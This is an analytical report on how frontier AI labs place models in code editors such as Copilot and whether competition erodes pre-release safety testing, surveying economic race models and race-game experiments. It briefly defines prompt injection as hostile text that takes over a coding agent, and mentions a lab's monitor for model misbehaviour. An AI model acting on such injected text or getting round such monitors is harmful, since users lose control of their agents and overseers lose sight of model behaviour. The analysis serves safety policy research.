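# Release timing, code-editor deals and safety pressure among frontier AI labs

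## How AI models reach code editors, and what safety pressure means

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. Their customers include software developers, who usually use the models through a code editor or a coding agent, a program that takes a task in plain language and changes the files itself. Many of these tools offer several labs' models in one menu, so a developer can switch from one lab's model to another's in seconds. If a place on that menu is worth a lot of money, labs have a reason to get new models onto it quickly, which may leave less time to check whether they are safe.

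As of December 2026, the main labs selling to developers are Anthropic (the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini) and SpaceXAI (Grok), formerly xAI, which the rocket company SpaceX absorbed in February. GitHub Copilot, an assistant that runs inside several editors, belongs to Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. SpaceX completed a $60 billion takeover of Copilot's rival Cursor in August and renamed it Grok Build at the start of December, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*. Older sources may use "Grok Build" for a separate coding agent that SpaceXAI already had. Developers can also buy Anthropic's Claude Code, JetBrains AI and Windsurf (now Devin Desktop), all of which appear in DevTools Review's *Best AI Coding Tools for CTOs & Engineering Managers (2026)* (2026). OpenAI has its own agent, Codex.

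### From internal use to general availability

A lab releases a model version, which is one fixed set of weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model responds). Each version has a release date, a name and a price. The lab's own staff use it first. The lab may then run a limited preview, giving the model to a chosen group of customers or testers before, or instead of, giving it to everyone. General availability means release to all paying customers.

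OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through all of these stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment evaluations, which test whether a model keeps to what its developers and users want, and which could block internal use. OpenAI then restricted use for a period before letting staff at large run Astra models as coding agents. On 3 September a limited set of organisations got access, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). GitHub (2026) announced general availability in Copilot on 4 September.

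Anthropic took longer to release its Mythos class of models. It judged existing safeguards insufficient and at first gave only a handful of organisations access. Less than three months later, in June 2026, it released a public version, Claude Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A restricted release can also run alongside a general one. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Anyone who pays can use Fable, whose safeguards block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted users get direct access to Mythos, for which Anthropic relaxes some of those safeguards.

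Safety testing means checking a model before release for dangerous capabilities, misuse and unwanted behaviour, whether the lab or an outsider does it. Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 evaluations itself, and also considered outside evaluators' findings in its launch decision. Unless otherwise noted, the results in the card come from the final model snapshots. Much of the work therefore has to fit between the end of training and the launch date, a period that a hurried lab would shorten.

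Each lab also has a written frontier safety policy that specifies which safeguards a model's capabilities require before development or release can continue. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which required OpenAI to have safeguards in place even for internal use. The law also sets some minimum requirements, and Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

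A lab reports its tests and their results in a system card. Anthropic dated its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to 1 September 2026, and GitHub (2026) announced Fable 5.1 in Copilot the same day. Buyers therefore got the safety evidence from the seller on the same day as the product. Labs also revise cards after launch. OpenAI revised Astra's card on three days in the month of launch, once to correct health scores distorted by a misconfigured evaluation. Anyone counting the tests a lab ran before a release therefore needs the launch-day version of the card.

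### Routes to a developer

The most direct route is the lab's own coding tool, such as Claude Code or Codex, where the lab decides which models appear. Labs also offer a programming interface (API), through which a customer's software sends requests straight to the model and the customer pays by the token, a fragment of a word. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter resell many labs' models through a single account. The large cloud companies do something similar, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as places to get its latest model. Developers can also reach models through a third-party editor with a model picker, a menu for choosing a model.

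A big launch tends to use all of these channels at once. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on the same day in Cursor, in its own coding agent, through its API and through three resellers, according to tbreak. A lab that owns an editor can also offer its models in competitors' editors. For example, GitHub lists Grok 4.5 in Copilot.

A lab and the vendor of a third-party editor usually need a distribution deal, a contract that lets the vendor offer the lab's model to its users. These contracts can include safety terms. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it relies on custom contracts with large partners to secure compliance with its terms and "safety at scale". Its contract with Cursor let it cancel for a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI did so in August and refused to supply future models, then reversed that decision in December under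 a new agreement with stronger protections on the use of its models' outputs.

### Listed, default, exclusive, or cheap for a while

A model is listed when it appears in the picker. Copilot offered only OpenAI's models until October 2024, when GitHub added models from Anthropic and Google, as described in *Bringing developer choice to Copilot with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. By May 2026, GitHub counted 22 supported models. Models are replaced quickly, and GitHub's retirement table includes 18 for the period from late October 2025 to 1 May 2026. Many employees don't get access as soon as a model is listed. When GPT-5.2-Codex arrived in January 2026, administrators at companies on business plans had to enable it before their staff could see it in the picker (GitHub, 2026).

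An editor's default model is the one it uses when the developer doesn't choose, including one selected by automatic routing. Copilot's routing is based on the difficulty of the task and the current health of each model's service, and paying users who leave the choice to it get a 10% discount, according to GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection*. A model can be listed in an editor but excluded from automatic selection, as Google's three Gemini models in Copilot were in May 2026. A company that owns a coding tool can also make its own model the default, as SpaceXAI did with Grok 4.5 in its coding agent in July, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*.

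Exclusivity, where the product offers no other lab's models, is stronger still. Copilot was effectively exclusive to OpenAI in its early years, whether or not a contract required it, since every model GitHub names from that period came from OpenAI. Promotions are weaker and temporary. When GitHub (2025) introduced Claude Opus 4.5, each request used one unit of a subscriber's allowance until 5 December 2025. By the following May, each request used three. SpaceXAI doubled subscribers' usage allowance for Grok 4.6's first week.

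Many developers use several labs' models side by side. A lab whose model is added to a code editor's model picker may therefore gain only some of a developer's work, so the value of the placement is hard to judge from the number of users alone.

### Competitive safety pressure

Competitive safety pressure is an incentive, created by rivals, to release earlier or do less safety work than a lab otherwise would. The main difficulty is knowing what the lab would do with the same model, staff, investors and legal duties but no close rivals. If it would have taken another month before release, or kept a stricter filter on dangerous requests, competition caused the difference. If rivals changed neither the release date nor the tests, and gave the lab no temptation to do less, there was no pressure. Nobody can observe the lab without its rivals, so all the evidence can only approximate this comparison.

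A lab may also delay a release despite pressure from its rivals, so a delay shows how the lab responded but not how strong that pressure was.

Racing dynamics are narrower than pressure in general. They occur when each lab's speed gives the others a reason to speed up, a pattern economists model as a race for a prize. This requires at least two labs reacting to each other, but pressure can affect just one, such as a lab hurrying to catch up with a leader that isn't reacting to it.

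A fast release is weak evidence that a lab skipped tests, because a lab with more computing power and staff can run its tests in parallel and finish sooner. Astra arrived in Copilot one day after its preview, but that gap doesn't show how long OpenAI had been testing the model.

Some causes of weak safety work would exist even in a market with one seller. A lab may believe its model is harmless, want it quickly for its own research, or make mistakes. The available tests may also be poor. Anthropic classed one Mythos 5.1 result, on running influence campaigns, as inconclusive because the model appeared to be too capable for the test and the test used simulated people as targets. That problem is hard to blame on competition, though a lab with more time might have built a better test.

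### Three links and their opposite

The argument that code editors matter for safety depends on three claims: placement in editors changes adoption, labs change release timing when adoption is at stake, and release timing changes safety work. If any of these is false, the argument fails. Labs could still be racing for something else, such as investors' money, so evidence of a race in general doesn't show that placement in editors changes adoption.

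Testing that first link requires changing a model's placement without changing the model. If an editor makes a model the default, with the same version at the same price, and the model's total use across all routes rises, that supports the link. It counts against the link if developers find the model they want regardless of its placement. Constantin noted that Cursor users could have kept using OpenAI's models after a cutoff with their own API keys.

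Cases that isolate the effect of a model's place in a code editor are rare because so much changes at once. Fable 5.2 launched at $8 per million input tokens, down from $10 for Fable 5.1, and Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, up from 32.4%. A surge in use after such a launch could come from the price, the model's ability or its prominence. Removals can mislead in the same way. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in Copilot on 12 June, three days after adding it, but this followed an announcement by Anthropic, whose own customers also lost access. The suspension therefore cannot show how much being in Copilot added to the model's use.

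Clustered release dates are weak evidence for the second link. Copilot gained Fable 5.1, Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in a single week, as the notices for the first two and the weekly summary from GitHub (2026) show. Labs watching each other would produce such a cluster, but so would similar training schedules or chance. It would be much better evidence if labs moved planned releases earlier after a rival's announcement, especially if they moved them further when more business was at stake. Dates that didn't change when rivals launched, or that depended only on when training ended, would count against the link. Planned dates are mostly known only inside the labs, so internal documents and staff testimony are unusually valuable here.

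The third link, from timing to safety work, would be stronger if models released early had fewer tests, less time with outside evaluators or later system cards than equally capable models released without time pressure. Serious flaws that a few more weeks of testing would probably have exposed would also support it. Hurried releases with equally thorough testing would count against it. In some cases, early release could even improve safety work, because labs learn about safety from seeing their models used. OpenAI says its experience of running Astra internally shaped the safeguards it launched for customers, including a system that monitors the model for misbehaviour. A lab may gain such knowledge by opening a small preview early, though it loses some if it cuts internal use short.

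A lab can also bypass the third link by keeping its launch date but loosening its safeguards to please customers. Filters that block legitimate work are an obvious target, and Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's filters make fewer such errors than Fable 5's did at launch. That could simply be better engineering. Anthropic designed the new filters to block the same risky exchanges as before, except that Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. To tell better engineering from a concession to customers, an investigator would have to measure both how many harmful requests get through and how many harmless ones get blocked.

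Buyers and editor vendors may instead reward safer models, so that competition increases safety work. A company's administrators can already leave a model switched off until they have read its system card, and a vendor can decline to make a doubtful model its default. GitHub already warns customers that some of the models it offers for evaluation may do worse on security-related prompts. Evidence that safety is rewarded would include sales or default slots going to the model with the better safety record when price and ability were close, or a lab taking extra time over testing to win cautious customers. It would count against this possibility if buyers chose on price and coding scores and ignored the system cards.

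Buyers may well reward safety measures more when the measures protect them than when they protect other people. Resistance to prompt injection, an attack in which hostile text hidden in a web page or file takes over the agent reading it, protects the paying customer. OpenAI advertised Astra's improvement from 96.23% to 99.79% on the company's own test of indirect attacks. A filter against biological weapons protects everyone else, and the customer mostly notices the legitimate questions it blocks. Anthropic met a version of this problem when it required customers of its Fable models to let it retain data for 30 days for safety monitoring. GitHub pointed out to Copilot users that other Claude models have no such requirement. Anthropic has since let eligible companies use Fable without the retention, although it is still preparing the replacement, a version of the monitoring that works on data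 stored in the customer's own systems.

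## Economic models of racing labs

Most formal models of competitive safety pressure treat AI development as a race for a prize. Modellers specify what a lab gains by finishing first and what it loses in an accident, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab can gain by changing only its own. Under some assumptions, rivalry makes profit-seeking labs less careful. It is unclear whether a place in a code editor is the kind of prize these models describe, and most of them barely account for customers.

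### Cutting safety to finish first

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first true AI, which they assumed would be very powerful. *AI & Society* published the model in 2016, and later papers on AI races often start from it.

Each team has a capability c and picks a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins, so every precaution lowers a team's chance of finishing first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

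If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the follower can win only with a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader's safety level is s, overtaking is worth just under s − 0.2 to the follower, because that is the probability that its AI would avoid disaster. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5s. The two values are equal at s = 0.4, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake. The probability of disaster is therefore 60%.

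The leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.5, the leader can take every precaution, but if the lead shrinks to 0.1, the probability of disaster rises to 80%. Closer races are therefore more dangerous, and halving the enmity between teams improves safety as much as doubling the lead.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. When μ is close to 0, skimping on safety decides the race, and the teams take no precautions.

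If no team knows any capability, even its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level s of μ/(en), capped at 1, which is total safety. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also brings an expected loss of ε/n, the extra risk of disaster multiplied by the team's chance of winning. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own recklessness, while the gain from cutting safety stays the same.

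More information makes it more dangerous too. With enmity at 1 and μ at 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing about capabilities can give a weak team a reason to take risks and a leader with a close rival a reason to hurry. But more teams and more information do not always raise the risk. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ of 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. When enmity and μ are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

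In this model, the race has a single finish line, and the winner's AI determines the outcome for everyone. This is a poor description of the market for coding models, because a lab that misses a month in Copilot's model picker can come back with its next version. It may be a fair description of a contest to build the last AI anyone needs to build.

### When rivals can agree to be careful

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, dropped the assumption that the race has a finish line and asked when two competing companies would both choose to be careful. A company "cooperates" if it maintains an acceptable level of responsible development, which includes being willing to delay a release until it has established that the system poses no danger to the public. It "defects" if it lowers that level to gain speed.

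The model has four payoffs. A company gets a if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone cuts corners and d if both do. If it thinks the other company will be careful with probability p, it should be careful itself when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

Suppose the payoffs are a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2. The company should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. If a court would make a corner-cutter pay damages, so that c falls to 2, the threshold drops to one-half. If c rises to 5, the company should cut corners whatever it expects its rival to do, because it gains by doing so even when it is certain that its rival will be careful.

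The inequality yields five conditions that favour cooperation: trust, a large gain when both companies are careful, a small loss from being careful alone, a small gain from cheating and a heavy loss when nobody is careful. Repeated dealings also help, since a company can build trust early and retaliate later. Cooperation is harder when the front-runners are close, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, because a small burst of speed can change who leads.

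In this account, buyers who can tell which products are safe pay less for the others, which reduces the gain from cheating. Askell and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why drug companies, which also profit from getting to market early, don't race to the bottom. Regulators, courts and buyers penalize them for failures. AI companies bear less of the cost of their failures because their customers can seldom judge how safe a complex model is, many of the harms fall on other people, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

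The argument assumes that speed is valuable, which Askell and colleagues acknowledged may not be true. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better. Askell and colleagues therefore presented their analysis as covering pessimistic scenarios, in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage. One source of that advantage is the difficulty of switching to another product. Switching is almost effortless in an editor with a model picker, so being first should be worth less there than in a product that locks its users in. But a company may also race perpetually just to stay ahead. Where the gap between companies is small, each still has a reason to hurry, and easy switching may even strengthen that reason, since users can leave as soon as a better model appears.

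### More firms, same resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows its progress. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of the pool goes into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

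In the model, firms keep racing even when there are so many of them that achieving AGI has a negative expected value for each. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Dziuda explained in an article by the authors' policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a firm that drops out will still suffer if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This would account for executives who warn about the technology while spending billions on it. It would also give them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every firm relieves each of the pressure to keep up.

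How restricting computing power affects the risk of doom also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the expected arrival of AGI. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, extra resources may also lower the risk of doom, because firms put some of them into safety, but the effect on risk reverses above that number. Dziuda preferred having fewer competitors and giving each more support.

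In the same model, a firm can sometimes make everyone safer by credibly committing to go slower, because its competitors slow down too. This result is attractive for labs that want to lead by example, but it depends on the details of the prize, as the next model shows.

### A prize for one lab and a danger for all

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, presents a quantitative model of the race between labs. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, the lab chooses how much goes to capability research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

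More capability research ends the takeoff period sooner. But safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a faster lab reaches each level of capability knowing less about how to control it. Slowing down, however, leaves the lab exposed for longer to the dangers of the models it already has. In Gan's baseline, the added knowledge outweighs the added exposure.

Two forces make labs go faster than they would if they acted together. The first is competition for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. In the baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other would win 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three were level. The second is the hazard externality: a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake, but each lab bears only part of the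 risk its own speed adds.

A lab's expected payoff is the probability that the industry survives, times a discount for the time the lab takes to arrive, times B + Πp. Here B is the value the lab keeps whoever wins, Π is the prize and p is the lab's chance of winning it. Gan then asked how much a month of delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole takeoff period, before a lab would accept it. For a racing lab the answer is

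Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the value of a head start and π the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs and r at 0.25%, the hazard externality raises the requirement from 0.25% to 0.75%. The contest adds another 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3%. A common rule that set the same research share for every lab, and maximised their joint payoff, would accept a month's delay for just 0.25%. The prize drops out of that calculation because some lab wins it however fast they all go.

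In the model, three racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. The rule nearly halts capability research, cutting its share of computing power from 50% to 0.06%. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

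Several of these figures are assumptions rather than forecasts. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and used them as inputs. The 69 months is a result of the model. Gan also imposed the 50% research share and then chose the value of a head start that would make racing labs settle on it. The contest accounts for most of the 8.3% requirement largely because of this fitting. The discount rate and the externality supply only 0.75%, so the contest has to supply the rest of what it takes to make labs race that fast.

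Gan's other main result is the contest's share of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. It depends on which of the two forces one removes first, and on the risk one assumes at the outset:

| Contest's share of the risk gap | Assumed risk of 75% | Assumed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed after the hazard externality | 39% | 20% |
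| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The order in which the contest and the externality are removed matters because their effects multiply. With the externality, a lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, so it reacts three times as strongly to any private gain from speed, including better odds of the prize. At an assumed risk of 75%, removing the contest alone lowers the chance of catastrophe to 12%, which leaves almost nothing for the externality to explain. Removing the externality alone lowers it to 33%, and the contest accounts for the rest. The claim that the contest explains over ninety percent of the gap therefore holds when the contest is removed first and the assumed risk is 75%. At an assumed risk of 25%, the externality explains more than half of the gap on average.

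The calibration also fails if the assumed risk of catastrophe is below about 11.8%, because no value of a head start then makes labs settle on 50% research. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were between 5% and 10%. Those estimates aren't directly comparable with the model's risk, which assumes a full-speed takeoff and should therefore be higher. But a reader who thinks even a full-speed takeoff has only a 10% chance of catastrophe can't use this calibration.

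In Gan's model, the risk is 53% with two labs instead of three, and 81% with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that risk rises with more labs, but their labs divide a fixed pool of computing power, while each lab Gan adds brings its own. Gan's figures assume that the number of labs doesn't affect the industry's total hazard at a given research share. If each extra lab adds its own hazard, labs may do less research as the field grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

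A cut by one lab alone reduces risk less here than a common rule. If one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This fall is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. The rivals' response to a small cut depends on the size of the prize. They slow down if the prize is large relative to what each lab keeps anyway, and speed up if the prize is small. Gan's baseline lies exactly on the boundary between these two cases.

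Audits alone don't slow the modelled race either, though they can make it less deadly. Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so each lab gains as much as before from going faster. If the audits led every lab to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, the labs would respond by raising capability research to 75%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety effort under a common rule, the risk would be 4.1%. An audit that could delay a launch would affect speed directly, but the model doesn't include launches.

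Complete openness is the other thing that stops the race. If every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance the frontier for all of them. Gan found that labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

### When shared danger slows the race

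In Gan's model, labs choose one research share and keep to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms observe each other and change their development speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which could represent alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed rate g that is slower than full-speed development. No disaster can occur while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can occur at any time, and the risk stays the same or rises as that firm moves further above. Before any disaster, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

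A firm that "races" advances at full speed forever, while a firm that "paces" advances no faster than the safety threshold once both firms have reached it. Whether racing or pacing can be an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would harm a firm as much as the actual risks of racing.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
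- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing for ever is not.

Each cutoff is the net loss a firm takes by slowing down, either together with its rival or alone. When both firms slow down, each loses some growth from its own capability but avoids some of the damage from its rival's, for a net loss of (1 − g)(α − β). If the danger is smaller than that, the firms do better by racing. A firm that slows down alone loses (1 − g)α and avoids none of the damage from its rival, so it will slow down against a rival that never does only if the danger is greater than (1 − g)α.

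With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh worked through a case between them, with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. The leader starts at the safety threshold, slightly ahead of the rival. If it expects the rival to pace after catching up, it does best to slow down. If it expects the rival to race regardless, it does better to race at once, which earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit, than to slow down until the rival catches up, which earns 0.3396. Both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring this about alone.

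Faster safety progress, higher risk and more patient firms all favour pacing, but none of them guarantees it. When risk rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as development at full speed.

A firm can also hide its capabilities. In an extension of the model, a new capability earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed deployment lag, L. A firm that secretly stops pacing can therefore develop at full speed for L before its rival notices. This gives it a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival starts racing too. If g is ½, a six-month lag gives a lead equal to three months of full-speed development. At low hazard the lag makes no difference, because firms wouldn't pace anyway. At intermediate hazard, firms keep pacing only if the lag is below a certain limit. At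 high hazard they keep pacing whatever the lag, because no firm wants such a dangerous lead. The economists concluded that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model teams were safest when they knew nothing. The results differ because those teams choose a safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much risk they take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to what they learn, and the prospect of a reaction deters cheating. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, looked at firms that cannot restart once they stop. When such firms monitor each other too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which both race forever and ruin is certain. Frontier labs release models repeatedly and follow each other's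 launches closely, so their situation is closer to that of the firms that can react.

### Looking for the customers

If placement in a code editor puts pressure on safety, a model of that pressure must include AI buyers and the channels through which AI reaches them. The race models include very little about either.

| Model | What firms compete for | Customers, products and distribution |
|---|---|---|
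| Armstrong and colleagues | Building the first AI | None |
| Askell and colleagues | Payoffs from caution or speed | Customers appear in the argument but not as players in the game; no distribution |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Reaching AGI first | None: resources go to speed or safety |
| Gan | A commercial prize after takeoff | Customers use computing power but add nothing to a lab's final payoff; no distribution |
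| Fudenberg and Koh | A continuing flow of profit | Profit depends on both firms' capabilities; no buyers or sales channels, and a fixed delay before deployment |

In Gan's model, the labs devote 45% of their computing power to customers at the baseline, but Gan deliberately left the revenue from those customers out of the final payoff to isolate the incentive to develop faster. This omission might matter a great deal for editor deals. A deal that brings in many paying users makes computing power more valuable for serving them, and chips used for that can't also do research, so more customers could slow a lab down. Their revenue could also pay for more chips, but in the model computing power grows at a fixed rate whatever a lab earns.

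The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that a developer that delays a release for additional testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The claim about editors is a specific case of this general claim, which none of the five models derives. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) includes a release race for market share and measures the cost of a release against the leading developers' combined revenue. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) let the lab choose its release date. The lab can give a new model to defenders before attackers get it, and it weighs the protection this gives against what it loses by waiting. But the analysis includes only one lab, so no rival can take its customers while it waits.

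Models with a supply chain have the opposite gap, since they leave out competition between AI providers. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), a single provider sells access to its model to several competing firms, which use it to make their own products. A code-editor vendor would fit the role of one of these firms well. The provider decides how much to spend on safety, each firm bargains over its access fee, and the firms can then add their own safety training. Only the firms pay when something goes wrong, but the provider still has a reason to invest in safety because firms will pay more for access to a safer model.

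However, bargaining gives the provider only part of the extra value, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests more in safety under a flat subscription than under a per-token fee. It also tends to invest more as it serves more firms, since one improvement benefits all of them. The race models might suggest instead that wider distribution reduces safety work.

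Tsoy's result covers everyday failures, such as toxic output and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophes. The main model has no rival provider and leaves out timing, so it can't show the effects of releasing late. The result supports the idea that an editor vendor would pay for resistance to prompt injection, but not that it would pay for a filter against biological weapons. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) also studied a general-purpose producer and the specialists who adapt its technology, and found that a weak legal minimum for safety can reduce investment in safety. The developers in their model share revenue and don't race each other.

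### What a deal with an editor would change

In Gan's model, an editor deal would most obviously affect κ, the value of a head start. Gan notes that arriving first may help without settling who leads, for example because customers can switch to a later model. Halving κ lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 29 and lowers the risk from 75% to 49%, while doubling it raises the risk to 81%. An exclusive contract that tied developers to one lab for years would raise κ, while a menu that lets them change models in seconds would lower it. On this reasoning, multi-model editors are among the less worrying ways to sell AI, and exclusive deals are more concerning.

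Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, easy switching between models can allow racing to continue at higher levels of danger. Suppose it makes profits depend more on having the best model, so that α rises from 2 to 3 and β from 1 to 2. If the hazard is constant above the safety threshold and g is still ½, the lower cutoff stays at 0.5 but the upper one rises from 1 to 1.5. Pacing is possible at the same levels of danger as before, but racing also remains possible at levels that would previously have ruled it out. If only β rises, say from 1 to 1.5, the lower cutoff falls to 0.25 and pacing becomes possible at less danger, because a race in which each firm damages the other more is worth less to both. The direction of the effect depends on how an editor changes profits, which theory cannot determine.

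The risk also depends on the size of the prize, which in Gan's baseline is half of everything at stake for the labs at the end of the takeoff period. Cutting that share to 25% lowers the risk to 49%. A default slot in an editor is a small prize by comparison, and the lab might lose it with the next release. It could matter more if early placement brings lasting advantages, such as revenue to buy chips or habits that developers are slow to change. The pressure would then come from those lasting advantages, which would have to be measured.

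Race models start from an assumed reward for being ahead and show how it affects speed and risk. They give good reason to expect trouble when the reward is large, the rivals are close and the harm falls on everyone. Evidence that an editor creates such a reward would have to come from sales and contracts, so citing race theory to show that editor deals erode safety assumes the point at issue. Even if an editor does create such a reward, a model in which labs hurry towards the end of a takeoff period has no bearing on whether a lab will drop a week of testing to match a rival's launch in Copilot.

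## Experiments in which people and AI models play a race

Theories of AI races predict what calculating players would do, but real players may behave differently. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to play a simplified AI race in pairs and recorded how often they gave up safety for speed. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Both experiments address only one link between code editors and safety, which is whether a rival's moves affect a player's speed. The game has no sales channels, and its rules dictate that going faster means being less safe.

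### How the game works

Each participant plays a company racing a competitor to "technological supremacy". In every round, both choose at the same time between Safe, which moves the company forward one step, and Unsafe, which moves it 1.5 steps. They also earn currency units, worth 2p each, which depend on both choices:

| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
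| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A player earns more in a round by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does, and two players who both choose Unsafe earn twice as much in that round as two who both choose Safe. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so a race takes nine rounds on average. The player with more steps wins a prize of 100 units, and tied players get 50 each. Only a winner can then suffer a setback, which wipes out the prize and everything else that player earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

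A short race between players A and B might go like this:

| Round | A | B | Total steps, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe, earns 1 | Safe, earns 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 2 | Unsafe, earns 2.4 | Safe, earns 0.6 | 2.5 and 2 |
| 3 | Unsafe, earns 2 | Unsafe, earns 2 | 4 and 3.5 |
| 4 | Safe, earns 1 | Safe, earns 1 | 5 and 4.5 |
| 5 | Safe, earns 1 | Safe, earns 1 | 6 and 5.5 |

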